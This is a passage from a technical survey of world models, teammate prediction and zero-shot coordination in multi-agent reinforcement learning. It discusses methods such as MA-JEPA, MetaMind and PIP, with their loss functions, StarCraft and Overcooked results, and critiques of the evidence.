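An auxiliary loss helps an agent learn more from each real game, while a world model is a learned simulator in which the agent can play extra games, using computing time but no real experience. Many of the versions for teams are based on Dreamer, a family of single-agent algorithms that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020.

### How a Dreamer-style agent learns

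*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) presents a team version called CA-MAMBA. Its world model represents each agent's situation in two parts. The memory mₜ is the hidden state of a recurrent network and summarises the past. The code xₜ is a set of random categorical variables for whatever the past doesn't determine, such as an enemy that has just come into view.

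The model learns two ways of producing the code. The posterior q(xₜ | mₜ, oₜ) uses the agent's current observation, while the prior p(xₜ | mₜ) has to guess from memory alone. Small networks called heads then reconstruct the observation and predict the reward. The core of the loss on recorded games is

L_model = L_observation + L_reward + w KL(q ‖ p)

The KL term trains the prior to agree with the posterior. The program can then run the model without any observations:

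1. It picks a moment from a recorded game and computes the memory and code from the real observation.
2. The policy chooses an action from the memory and code.
3. The recurrent network updates the memory, the prior supplies a new code, and the heads predict the reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a fixed number of times, 14 in CA-MAMBA. The critic estimates the return from there on.
5. The program updates the policy to make actions with high imagined returns more likely.

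A Dreamer agent plans only in the sense that its policy was trained on futures predicted by its world model, a process researchers call imagination. During play, the policy chooses actions directly, without a search.

An auxiliary future-state loss such as OMG's trains a similar prediction but uses it only to shape the embedding. The policy still learns from real rewards, and the embedding may be useful even if the decoder is somewhat wrong. A Dreamer-style agent trains its policy on the world model's predictions, so the policy can learn to pursue rewards that exist only in the model. The world model also takes the agent's action as an input, so the agent can simulate actions that nobody took in the recorded games.

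### Why teammates look like noise

Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *MA-JEPA*, explain the difficulty with an example from StarCraft. A model that knows only one agent's action can't predict whether an enemy will survive the next step, because that depends on which target the whole team attacks.

Suppose an enemy dies only if all three members of a team fire at it in the same step, and each of the ego agent's two teammates fires with probability 0.5. When the ego agent fires, a model without information about the teammates can do no better than predict a 25% chance that the enemy dies. Such a model treats the teammates' choices as randomness in the environment. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, writes that world models typically compress teammates' behaviour as "undifferentiated noise". This noise also changes as the teammates learn. If each later fires with probability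 0.9, the true chance rises to 81%, but a model trained on old games still predicts 25%.

A joint model that receives all three actions can predict the result with certainty, and its prediction stays correct when the teammates' policies change. But a policy trained on the joint model's internal state learns to rely on information it won't have during play.

*MA-Dreamer* (Lobos-Tsunekawa, Srinivasan and Spranger, 2022) was an early attempt to solve both problems. It first shows what goes wrong when each agent imagines alone. In its example, one player can see a second player, who is facing away and about to turn round. The first player's model predicts that the second will walk out of view. The second player's model predicts the turn, but it also predicts an empty field, because that player has never seen the first. The two imagined futures contradict each other, so the agents can't practise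 together in them.

MA-Dreamer adds a global model, which receives every agent's observations or the full state. This model uses its internal state to estimate what the internal state of each agent's individual model would be. Each agent's policy picks an action based on the estimate for that agent, and the global model uses all the actions to compute the next step. After training, the agents act using only their individual models.

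Lobos-Tsunekawa and colleagues tested MA-Dreamer in simulated football, giving it 5 million steps of experience and the baselines, PPO and MADDPG, 30 million. In one task, a "speaker" saw the whole field but could only send symbols to a player with limited vision. MA-Dreamer scored 42.5, MADDPG 1.5 and PPO −2.7. Without shared imagination, MA-Dreamer produced no usable score. When two players both had limited vision, only MA-Dreamer with shared imagination and communication earned a positive reward, 11.8. The researchers report the best model from each method with no measure of spread, so the large gaps are more informative than the exact scores.

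### How MA-JEPA predicts the next observation

MA-JEPA, published in September 2026, keeps the joint model out of the policy's input in a different way. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an embedding of the next observation instead of reconstructing the observation. It therefore doesn't have to preserve details needed only for reconstruction.

All agents share one local model, but each keeps its own history. An encoder turns the observation into an embedding eₜ. A transformer summarises earlier codes and actions in a memory mₜ, and the posterior combines mₜ and eₜ into the current code xₜ. The policy receives mₜ and xₜ.

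The local model learns by predicting a target embedding ēₜ from a second encoder, which follows the first one slowly. After each update, the program moves the second encoder 1% of the way towards the first. The two main losses are

L_post = d(P₁(mₜ, xₜ), ēₜ)

L_dyn = d(P₂(mₜ), ēₜ)

where P₁ and P₂ are small prediction networks and d is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. L_post makes the agent's state retain what it has just observed. L_dyn has to predict the same embedding from memory alone, which trains the memory to anticipate observations. The full local loss is

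L_local = 2L_post + 2L_dyn + 0.05L_SIGReg + L_legal + L_prior + 0.1L_posterior

If the encoder gave every observation the same embedding, the predictions would have no error but would be useless. L_SIGReg prevents this by pushing the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution. L_legal is the error in predicting which actions are available. The last two terms pull the prior and the posterior towards each other, mostly by moving the prior.

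The joint model connects the agents. It receives all their local states and actions and outputs a prediction êₜ₊₁ of each agent's next embedding. Its loss is

L_joint = 2L_emb + L_int + 0.05L_align + L_reward + L_continue + L_legal + L_alive

L_emb is the cosine distance between êₜ₊₁ and the target embedding. Cosine distance does not depend on a vector's length, so another term, L_int, compares êₜ₊₁ element by element with the output of the current encoder. L_align compares the code that the posterior infers from the real embedding with the code it infers from the predicted one. The remaining terms cover the reward, whether the game continues, the legal actions and which agents are alive.

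In imagination, each agent chooses an action from its own local state, and the joint model predicts the embedding of each agent's next observation. The posterior then processes this embedding as it would a real one. Information about the whole team therefore affects the imagined game, but each policy receives only the kind of state it will have in a real game. Each imagined sequence lasts five steps. The joint model and the central critic run only during training.

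### The multi-step heads

Four further heads predict each agent's embedding 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps ahead, with their errors weighted about 0.37, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.15. The heads for the longer horizons receive everyone's current action and the ego agent's recorded later actions, but not the teammates' later actions. Predicting eight steps ahead therefore requires anticipating the effects of what the teammates will do. This is the closest MA-JEPA comes to predicting intentions, although no loss trains it to predict a teammate's action or destination.

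A related loss trains the model to make its predictions depend on the ego agent's own actions. It replaces the agent's last action before the horizon with each legal alternative, and penalizes the model unless the prediction for the real action is closer to the real future than the alternative's prediction by at least 0.1 in cosine similarity. If the real action scores 0.90 and an alternative scores 0.85, the loss is 0.05. An alternative that scores 0.75 adds nothing. Kaplowitz and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can lead to the same observation, in which case the loss penalizes the model for correctly predicting the same future for both.

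These heads are auxiliary targets, because imagination uses only the one-step joint model. A separate loss trains that model for repeated use. The model runs for five steps on its own predictions, and the loss compares the results with the recorded game after steps 2, 4 and 5.

### Results on eight StarCraft maps

Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA with DMAWM, a world model that reconstructs observations, and with three methods that have no world model: MAPPO, QMIX and MAT, which uses a transformer as its policy. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over up to three runs.

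| Map | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | MAPPO | QMIX | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 13.7 | 51.3 |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 8.0 | 31.3 | 16.5 |
| 8m | 100,000 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 65.7 | 83.0 | 26.0 |
| MMM | 100,000 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 77.0 | 21.7 | 32.0 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
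| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| corridor | 400,000 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MA-JEPA beat all three methods that lack a world model on seven maps. QMIX did poorly partly because the training budget was small. Its settings gradually reduce the share of random actions over the first 100,000 steps, so on six of the maps it was still exploring right up to the test.

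MA-JEPA and DMAWM performed about equally well. MA-JEPA did better on four of the eight maps, tied on one and did worse on three, but DMAWM's average was slightly higher, at 85.8% compared with 84.0%. Predicting embeddings therefore seems to work about as well as reconstructing observations. On corridor, MA-JEPA was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points compared with 44.9 for DMAWM.

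MA-JEPA did worst relative to DMAWM on 3s_vs_4z, where units have to approach, shoot and retreat repeatedly. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest that this pattern may last longer than the five steps MA-JEPA imagines, and that the model may not represent it consistently. The number of imagined steps can't be the whole explanation, since DMAWM imagined only four and won 95.7% of its games there.

The ablations test whether errors in the joint model's predictions should also train the local representations, as an auxiliary loss would. Embedding errors can do this through one route, and errors in predicting rewards, survival and the end of the game through another. The averages cover three maps with three runs each.

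| Joint errors that also train the local model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 77.0% |
| Reward, survival and game end only | 71.1% |
| Embeddings only | 69.8% |
| Neither | 73.9% |

Using both routes gained only 3.1 points over using neither, and using either one alone did worse than using neither. Blocking the embedding errors hurt performance on 2s3z but helped on 3s_vs_4z. Because the differences are small and there were three runs, the auxiliary effect could be close to zero. All four versions kept the joint model and the imagined practice, so the ablations don't measure how much either contributes.

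### Does a world model learn intentions unasked?

Learning to predict observations can teach a model to represent what a teammate is about to do, because the teammate's movements change what the ego agent sees. But the training signal for this is limited, since a reconstruction loss covers the whole view and one teammate may take up very little of it.

*Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023) offers early evidence from agents that did not share a reward. Two agents ate apples from a single patch, where apples grew back faster when more were left uneaten. Each agent could temporarily remove the other with a laser beam. Each trained its own DreamerV2 model from images, without any loss for modelling the other agent.

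After 2,000 episodes, the DreamerV2 agents ate more apples per agent than those trained with PPO or R2D2, neither of which uses a world model. The PPO and R2D2 agents kept eating every apple in the patch, while the DreamerV2 agents left the last one and waited for more to grow.

To see what the models had learned, Ríos and colleagues used them to predict image sequences from selected starting images. The predicted images showed the other agent among the apples, eating them. It often appeared as a blur across several cells, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty about where it would go. Some sequences also showed the ego agent attacking.

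The images suggest that the model had learned where the other agent tends to go. But a blur over the apples could equally come from averaging all past games, without inferring anything about this agent in this episode. Matiisen and colleagues' probes, which beat chance, are stronger evidence of such inference, though in agents without a world model. The DreamerV2 agents also don't need a model of the other agent to leave an apple, since predicting how apples grow back is enough.

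Leroy-Stone proposed in May 2026 to make the teammate an explicit part of the model, and reports no experiments. The proposal divides the code into x_env for the environment and x_team for the teammate. One decoder reconstructs the observation from x_env, and another predicts the teammate's next action from x_team. The additional loss for one step is

L_ToM = −log π̂(aʲₜ | x_team) + α KL(q(x_team | mₜ) ‖ p(x_team | mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))

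The first term is the usual action-prediction loss, and the second keeps the teammate's part of the code consistent over time. In imagination, the program could sample different values of x_team to train the policy with different kinds of partner. The agent wouldn't need messages or its partner's observations, but it would have to see the partner's actions.

The division may not be as clean as intended. The observation usually shows where the teammate is, and only x_env can reconstruct the observation, so x_env has to carry information about the teammate too. Leroy-Stone plans tests in the particle environments, in Overcooked with unseen partners, and in Melting Pot, a collection of social games. Training the same model with and without L_ToM would also show whether an ordinary world model already learns what the extra loss is meant to teach.

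### MetaMind: inferring goals in order to plan

*MetaMind*, from March 2026, combines a world model with theory of mind and searches during play. At each step, the agent samples many action sequences, predicts where they lead, improves the best ones and carries out the first action.

Each agent has a goal vector g and a belief bₜ, which its network computes from the current observation. The agent first learns to work backwards from its own actions to its own goal and belief:

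L_inv = Σₜ [ ‖ĝₜ − g‖² + ‖b̂ₜ − bₜ‖² ]

The labels need no manual annotation, because the program already stores this agent's goal and belief. A second loss trains the agent's policy to reproduce the original actions from the inferred goal and belief. The agent then applies the same networks to its teammates' actions, predicts what they will do next and merges the results into a forecast of its own next belief. As in SOM, this assumes that teammates act as the agent itself would. A proof in *MetaMind* guarantees that the inferred goal is correct, but only if the mismatch between the two agents is less than half the gap that separates the goals.

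MetaMind was tested on 13 StarCraft maps with 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Its average win rate was higher than that of MARIE, a world model with centralised training, on nine maps and lower on four. The mean difference was about 2.4 percentage points, and the largest lead was 80.4% to 72.4% on 3s_vs_5z. DCWMC, whose agents learn separately and exchange messages, was behind on every map.

These results don't show that inferring goals helps. The settings list only one goal for nine of the twelve maps they describe, so on those maps the agents had no goals to distinguish between. MetaMind also searches during play, and the experiments include no version without the theory-of-mind component.

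In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced one member of a fully trained team with an agent from another training run. Over eight maps, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 62.7%, and MARIE's averaged 25.9%. The large gap fits the idea that MetaMind relies less on habits shared within one team. But MetaMind could adjust its belief inference to the newcomer from a short stretch of behaviour, which may account for part of the difference.

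The method needs to see its teammates' actions and assumes that everyone has the same task. *MetaMind* names both as limitations.

### Sending an imagined plan to teammates

Agents that can communicate don't have to infer one another's plans. CA-MAMBA's agents exchange their previous actions and codes during play, which tells each one what its teammates have done and observed. When two agents controlled a simulated two-legged robot, their average reward fell from 2,527 to 982 if they acted without these messages, although the runs varied widely. When four agents controlled a four-legged robot, the messages made no clear difference.

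In *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Sung (2021) had agents send teammates messages about what they were going to do. In their method, Intention Sharing, an agent predicts its teammates' actions, predicts its own next observation and chooses its next action with its current policy. It repeats this to imagine a sequence of five steps, including the present one. An attention network compresses the sequence into a message of three or five numbers, which teammates receive one step later.

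Over ten runs, Intention Sharing did better than four other communication methods in predator-prey, a navigation task and a traffic junction. Its advantage was clearest with four predators that could catch prey only in pairs, where sharing imagined plans improved on no communication but sharing learned messages about the past and present did not. In one episode with three predators, two initially planned to go left. After the first exchange of messages, one changed its plan and headed for the centre.

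Kim and colleagues also tested agents that used their imagined sequence as an extra input but sent no messages. These did worse than Intention Sharing with both two and three predators, so sharing a plan was more useful than privately predicting the future. How the message summarised the plan also mattered. With four predators, agents that sent a simple average of the imagined steps ended up doing no better than agents that didn't communicate. The attention network gave about a third of its weight to the present step, so the messages were only partly about the future. Imagining seven steps instead of three or five slowed training.

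*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compared plan messages with messages whose meaning the agents had to develop themselves. Two agents on a grid had to stand on different goals, and each could see only two cells away. In the plan version, a small network predicted the next three steps and turned them into a message.

| Grid | No messages | Learned messages | Plan messages |
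|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The two versions differ much in success, but their messages also differ much in size. A learned message was a single bit, while a plan message had eight symbols with eight possible values each, or 24 bits. Hill and colleagues also tried larger learned messages, but training failed with all but the smallest, so a shortage of bits alone is less likely to explain the difference in success. The plan version also had additional networks, and a fair control would give the same networks the agent's present state instead of an imagined future.

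It isn't clear that the messages contained plans. Kim and colleagues trained their predictors on what actually happened next, but in the training procedure that Hill and colleagues describe, the imagining network learns only from reward, and no loss compares an imagined state with the real one. The 0.0% for agents without messages is also suspicious. With 200 steps per episode, two agents searching the grid separately should sometimes end up on different goals, so this baseline probably failed to train.

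### Measured differences from auxiliary losses

None of these experiments compares a world-model agent with an agent that has an auxiliary loss under the same learning algorithm. Chen and colleagues' tests come closest. Their lookahead agents, which practise updates in a learned environment model, beat TAPPO's teammate representation in all twelve tasks, but the two methods build on different algorithms. Comparing results across publications is unreliable because even the same baseline can score differently. On the map 2s3z, MAPPO won 8.0% of its games after 100,000 steps in the MA-JEPA experiments and 31.2% in the MetaMind experiments.

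Comparisons with model-free methods give a good measure of how much real experience a world model saves. Shmueli and Shperberg added a penalty for lost units to StarCraft and tested 24 combinations of map and casualty limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian, a version of MAPPO that handles such limits, typically needed ten to twenty times as much experience to match what CA-MAMBA achieved with its world model in 100,000 steps. With fifty times as much experience, MAPPO-Lagrangian did better on both wins and units lost in 18 of the 24 cases. The world model therefore sped up learning but did not improve the final results. There is no comparable figure for how much experience auxiliary losses save.

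The known increases in computing time from auxiliary losses are modest. BEPAL's extra heads lengthened training by about 8%. The StarCraft comparisons of world models count only real steps, so they leave out the computation needed to run the imagined ones.

Errors accumulate in a world model because each imagined step starts from the previous one, whereas a decoder for an auxiliary loss always starts from real history. *MetaMind* reports that win rates generally rose as the imagined sequence grew from 5 to 15 steps, and that 20 steps brought less benefit. The exact figures are less dependable, since one map has a win rate of 43.0% in this test and 29.8% in the main results, although both supposedly used 15 steps.

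Shmueli and Shperberg measured the error directly and found that the imagined games were safer than the real ones in 17 of 18 runs. On the StarCraft map 8m, the model underestimated losses by about a third. The network that predicts the cost of a given situation was nearly unbiased, so most of the error must come from predicting which situations the team would get into. One source of such errors is specific to teams. CA-MAMBA, like MA-JEPA, samples each agent's next code separately, so if an enemy is equally likely to go left or right, one agent may imagine it on the left while its teammate imagines it on the right. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that perfect predictions for each agent would not remove this error.

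A joint world model doesn't go out of date merely because teammates' policies change during training, since it takes the team's actions as inputs and the current policies supply them. By contrast, a training label such as a teammate's next action does change with the policy. However, the finished policy has practised only with its own team. MARIE won 81% of its games on average with familiar teammates but scored much lower after one of them was replaced, which suggests that accurate joint predictions during training help little with an unfamiliar teammate.

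## Tests with unfamiliar partners and with people

In his master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, Ruhdorfer (2023) tested whether learning to predict one partner helps an agent cooperate with others. The agents played Overcooked and learned to predict up to three things about their partner: its next goal (the next game event it would trigger, such as picking up a tomato), its next action, and its neural state (the activations inside its policy network).

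The agents first learned by self-play in fixed pairs. The table shows each agent's average score with its training partner and with the other three kinds of agent.

| Prediction tasks | Asymmetric Advantages, own partner | Asymmetric Advantages, others | Many Orders, own partner | Many Orders, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.7 | 204.4 | 105.5 | 67.7 |
| Goal | 192.9 | 174.4 | 109.6 | 66.8 |
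| Goal and action | 224.3 | 157.7 | 115.8 | 58.2 |
| Goal, action and neural state | 308.3 | 177.3 | 129.6 | 75.2 |

(The averages with others come from the thesis's pairwise scores. Its own summary gives different values for three of the agents in Many Orders, including 86.7 for the agent with no prediction task.)

Each added task raised the score with the familiar partner in both kitchens. But in Asymmetric Advantages, all three predicting agents did worse with unfamiliar partners than the plain agent did. The pairwise scores for Many Orders are more mixed, so the harm is clear only in Asymmetric Advantages.

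The problem was clearer with a scripted partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, the cook on the right had learned only to load the pots, because its training partner always delivered the soup. When the scripted partner also only loaded pots, the plain agent scored 0.6 and the agent with all three prediction tasks scored 0.0.

Ruhdorfer then trained agents with varied partners, using two methods. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) rewards the training partners for acting differently from one another. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) gives them private preferences, such as liking tomatoes more than onions. With scripted partners in both kitchens, the three prediction tasks raised the average score of MEP agents from 204.7 to 307.2. Most of this gain came from Many Orders, where MEP without prediction barely worked. In Asymmetric Advantages, the gain was only about 5%. HSP agents scored about 310 with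 or without prediction. So prediction no longer hurt once the training partners varied, but it was almost unnecessary in this test when those partners had private preferences.

### Why a model of familiar teammates can mislead

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner never met in training. Researchers often measure it by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Agents can score much lower in cross-play than with the partners they trained with. In an example from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents start in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid, and each has to reach a different one of four destinations. The destinations can be assigned in 24 ways, any of which works if the whole team follows it. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990.0 with copies of themselves and 77.4 in cross-play.

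In Matiisen and colleagues' probing study, the agents likewise kept to their favourite landmarks when they met fixed-landmark partners. A prediction loss does not discourage such habits. Suppose a teammate always goes north in training, and the decoder learns to give north a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01. If a new teammate is equally likely to choose any of the four destinations and the decoder still gives north 0.99, the average loss is about 4.3, compared with 1.4 for an even guess. The ego agent would be better off with no prediction than with a confident one learned from a different teammate.

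*PopGen* (2026) reports event counts from Overcooked games with unfamiliar partners. One cook trained by self-play had specialised in plating soup. When its new partner loaded the pot but didn't start it, the cook fetched about 22 dishes per episode and served no soup, because it never started the pot either. When the new partner did the plating, the cook did almost nothing and put no onions in the pot. PopPlay, a cook trained with varied partners, put in about five onions per episode in that situation.

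Kang and colleagues' results also help to separate the effect of prediction from the effect of the choice of training partners. One of their baselines, E3T, trains the ego agent to predict its partner's next action. Its training partners mix the agent's own policy with random moves. E3T scored 990.0 in self-play but only 130.8 in cross-play.

Kang and colleagues use the same kind of action prediction and random moves in their method, State-Blocked Coordination, but add more structured partners. They pick states from recorded play and penalise a partner for going near them, so the partner has to find another way to do the task. As training goes on, the program less often picks states that are essential to the task. The ego agent practises with these partners without being told which states they avoid. It scored 982.0 in self-play and 957.2 in cross-play. The two methods differ in other ways,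 including tuning, but such a large gap between their scores suggests that the partners mattered far more than the prediction.

Even accurate information about a partner's actions doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* reports tests of transformer agents that received their teammates' true actions as input, across six kitchens and four families of scripted teammates. The agents still didn't improve from one episode to the next, although access to the actions seemed to prevent some severe failures. Besides knowing what its partner does, the ego agent has to learn which response suits which partner.

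### How PIP models a partner that is out of sight

PIP combines varied partners with explicit predictions of their intentions. Yang, Jeong and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea published it in October 2026 in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Its main test is Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it and often cannot see its partner.

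The training partners come from a generator based on an earlier method, GAMMA. GAMMA trains a variational autoencoder, the type of network that OMG uses to compress states, on recordings of many different agents. The decoder can then act as a partner. It receives a random code and the partner's observations so far, and outputs the partner's next action. Different codes produce different styles of play.

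When agents have a limited view, two styles can look alike in the recordings, and the autoencoder may give them almost the same code. PIP therefore trains two autoencoders: a teacher that receives both agents' views, and a student that receives only one agent's view and learns to match the teacher's codes. The student's decoder then generates the partners.

The ego agent has a recurrent belief network with two sets of targets. The first set describes the partner's behaviour. Instead of predicting the next action alone, the network predicts a discounted count of actions over a near period and a later one:

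reaction(a) ∝ Σₖ 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ · 1[aʲₜ₊ₖ = a], for k from 1 to 9

tendency(a) ∝ Σₖ 0.97ᵏ⁻¹⁰ · 1[aʲₜ₊ₖ = a], for k from 10 to the end of the episode

The term 1[…] is 1 if the partner took action a at that step and 0 otherwise. The ∝ means the program rescales the counts to add up to 1. If the partner moves left four times and then interacts with objects five times, the reaction target is 0.56 for "left" and 0.44 for "interact", because earlier actions get more weight.

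These targets mostly ignore the order of the actions. In Yu and colleagues' example of a walk with two steps up and two to the right, "up" has a share between 0.45 and 0.55 whichever of the six routes the partner takes. This avoids much of the difficulty of predicting exact sequences, but the counts alone aren't enough to predict where the partner will end up.

The second set of targets covers the partner's location now and 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. The network predicts a probability for each 2 × 2 block of the map. A label that named the true block would ask the agent to know something it often couldn't, so the label is a mixture:

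label = 0.4 × (a blur around the true location) + 0.6 × (places the partner could have reached)

The second part starts from where the ego agent last saw its partner and widens over time. After 50 steps without a sighting, it covers the whole map evenly. If the partner could have reached five blocks, all equally likely, and the blur falls entirely on the true one, that block gets 0.52 and each of the others gets 0.12. The location loss also gives more weight to moments when the partner is out of sight.

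PIP keeps the belief network's memory separate from the memory that the policy uses to choose actions. It blocks the policy's gradient at the belief memory, as LIAM does at its encoder. The belief reaches the policy as an addition to the policy's own memory mₜ:

m̄ₜ = mₜ + W[rₜ, uₜ] + c

Here rₜ summarizes the belief memory, and uₜ measures uncertainty about the partner's current location, from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even spread over the map. The policy chooses its action based on m̄ₜ. W and c start at zero, so the belief has no effect at first, and the policy learns from reward how to use it.

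### Results with held-out partners

Yang and colleagues built 24 test partners for each layout by rewarding or penalising particular habits, such as washing plates or chopping ingredients. They kept the 12 that required the most varied responses and used none of them in training. The scores below are averages over 120 episodes, with standard errors.

| Layout | GAMMA | Best of the six other methods | PIP |
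|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 163.3 ± 10.6 | 165.5 ± 10.6 | 249.0 ± 12.2 |
| Hallway | 57.7 ± 3.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 | 78.1 ± 5.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 19.8 ± 5.3 | 24.0 ± 4.3 | 25.4 ± 8.9 |
| Ring | 48.5 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 | 125.8 ± 5.6 |

PIP had the highest average in all four layouts, although its lead in Forced Coordination was far too small to be meaningful. Its relative gain was largest in Ring, where agents move round a loop and lose sight of each other behind the centre. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hidden partner is easier to predict there because it can move in only a few directions. The evaluation counts episodes rather than training runs, so the standard errors may understate how much results vary between training runs.

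PIP also scored higher in a version of Overcooked with a limited view, at 402.3 compared with 349.6 for GAMMA and 325.9 for GOAT, a similar method that searches for partners the agent handles badly. In a mining game from Melting Pot, PIP scored 213.5 with three scripted bots, compared with 171.3 for GAMMA and 153.1 for GOAT.

### What the ablation credits to prediction

The ablation in the Open layout adds the improved partner generator and the two beliefs to GAMMA in different combinations.

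| Partner generator | Beliefs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| GAMMA's | None | 163.3 ± 10.6 |
| GAMMA's | Behaviour and location | 183.1 ± 12.3 |
| PIP's | None | 181.6 ± 9.1 |
| PIP's | Behaviour | 211.0 ± 8.5 |
| PIP's | Location | 213.2 ± 5.2 |
| PIP's | Behaviour and location | 249.0 ± 12.2 |

With GAMMA's generator, the two beliefs added 19.8 points. The better generator added 18.3 points without the beliefs. Neither gain is much larger than its standard error. The beliefs and the better generator together added 85.7 points, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. With the better generator, the beliefs therefore added 67.4 points, split about evenly between the belief about behaviour and the belief about location.

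So in the ablation, most of the improvement comes from the combination. A likely reason is that the belief network can learn to tell partners apart only if they behave differently in training, and the policy can learn to use the belief only if different partners need different responses. The ablation measures the gain from a better source of varied partners, not the full value of variety, because even its starting point, GAMMA, trains with a good variety of generated partners.

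A further control shows that prediction can lower the reward. Yang and colleagues attached ordinary prediction heads to GAMMA's policy network and trained them to predict the partner's current action and future locations. The reward in Open fell from 163.3 to 88.7. A network enlarged to about PIP's size scored 96.0 with the heads and 145.8 without them, so PIP's gain doesn't come from size either.

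This result fits the idea that prediction and reward compete when they train the same features, which is why PIP blocks the gradient. But the heads also had different targets from PIP's beliefs, and badly chosen loss weights could cause a similar drop. A better test would be PIP with its own targets and an unblocked gradient, which the published controls don't include.

To see whether the trained policy relied on its belief, Yang and colleagues set the belief message to zero during play and left everything else unchanged. This had little effect on the policy's choices while the partner was visible. The effect was largest soon after the partner disappeared and smaller after a long absence, when the belief had become vague. It also reduced reward to set the message to zero, especially with the partners that spent the most time out of view.

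The policy had never trained with a zeroed message, so some of this loss may come from the disruption itself, as in Petran and Edelkamp's test with a blanked-out map. But the loss was greatest where the belief should matter most, which is good evidence that the policy uses the information. The location predictions also beat simple rules, such as assuming the partner keeps moving in the same direction, most clearly just after the partner left the view.

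The beliefs may be useful even when nothing is hidden from the ego agent. In another test in Open, Yang and colleagues trained each method with a full view and gave the ego agent a full view during play, while its test partners kept their limited view. PIP scored 256.2, GAMMA 143.3 and GOAT 103.0. With a full view, PIP's teacher autoencoder has no extra information to pass on, so PIP's lead over GAMMA probably comes mainly from the beliefs. MIX likewise helped the prey even when the prey could see all the predators.

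### PIP with 66 people

Sixty-six people practised the controls and recipes in a tutorial, then played Burrito-PO with GAMMA, GOAT and PIP in random order, for two minutes each. They didn't know which agent was which, and they too saw only the area around their own character.

| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 355.7 ± 19.7 | 370.4 ± 18.4 | 476.0 ± 22.7 |
| People who ranked it first | 10 | 8 | 48 |
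| Predictability (1–7) | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
| Adaptability (1–7) | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.89 |
| Overall teamwork (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

PIP did better than both other agents in reward, ranking and every survey category, and the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is stronger evidence than most tests with simulated partners provide, because people hesitate, make mistakes and change their minds in ways the researchers didn't program. But the games were short and the agents were new to the players, so the results can't show whether people would learn to work around GAMMA's or GOAT's habits over time.

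The study compared complete methods and didn't include PIP without its beliefs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement people noticed came from prediction and how much from the training partners. The higher rating for predictability is about how well people could anticipate the agent, which the belief losses don't train directly. An agent that anticipates its partner may get in the way less and so seem easier to predict.

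Yang and colleagues acknowledge that PIP's training labels, the partner's true positions and actions, could be difficult or expensive to collect outside a simulator.

### CECP: new partners in new kitchens

PIP trains a separate agent for every layout. Agents trained in a single layout generally can't help in a kitchen they have never seen, although people usually can. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CEC, which instead trains one self-play agent with only one partner across a huge range of generated layouts.

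*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Patrick Zhang, Yancheng Liang and colleagues, November 2026) adds varied partners to training. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains several CEC agents separately and saves early, middle and late versions of each, which differ in both skill and habits. A new agent then trains with these versions as fixed partners across generated kitchens.

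The new agent has an auxiliary next-state loss:

L_pred = −log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

The decoder receives the embedding and the ego agent's action but not the partner's action, so it can predict the next state fully only if the embedding contains information about what the partner is about to do. Unlike PIP, CECP trains the encoder on both reward and prediction.

The loss contains no separate term for the partner's actions, but Zhang and colleagues can infer the predicted movement by comparing the partner's current position with its position in the agent's predicted state. A predicted position one cell to the left implies a move left, and an unchanged position implies that the partner will stay still. This method doesn't identify actions such as putting an onion in a pot, although the predicted number of onions can reveal them.

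The accuracy of the predicted movements was well above chance throughout an episode with AI partners, and also above chance with people. There are five possible movements, so guessing at random would be right one time in five. Always predicting the most common movement would be a stricter baseline, since cooks may spend a lot of time standing still.

The predictions were also more accurate in games where people scored higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. Accurate predictions could also have raised the scores by helping the agent cooperate with its partner.

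The performance tests cover three kinds of partner:

- In cross-play, CECP had a higher average return over the five standard Overcooked kitchens than self-play, CEC and four methods that train with varied partners or learn to identify them. CECP and CEC had never trained in those kitchens, whereas the other methods had trained in each one separately. In 100 more unseen kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed and CECP still beat CEC.
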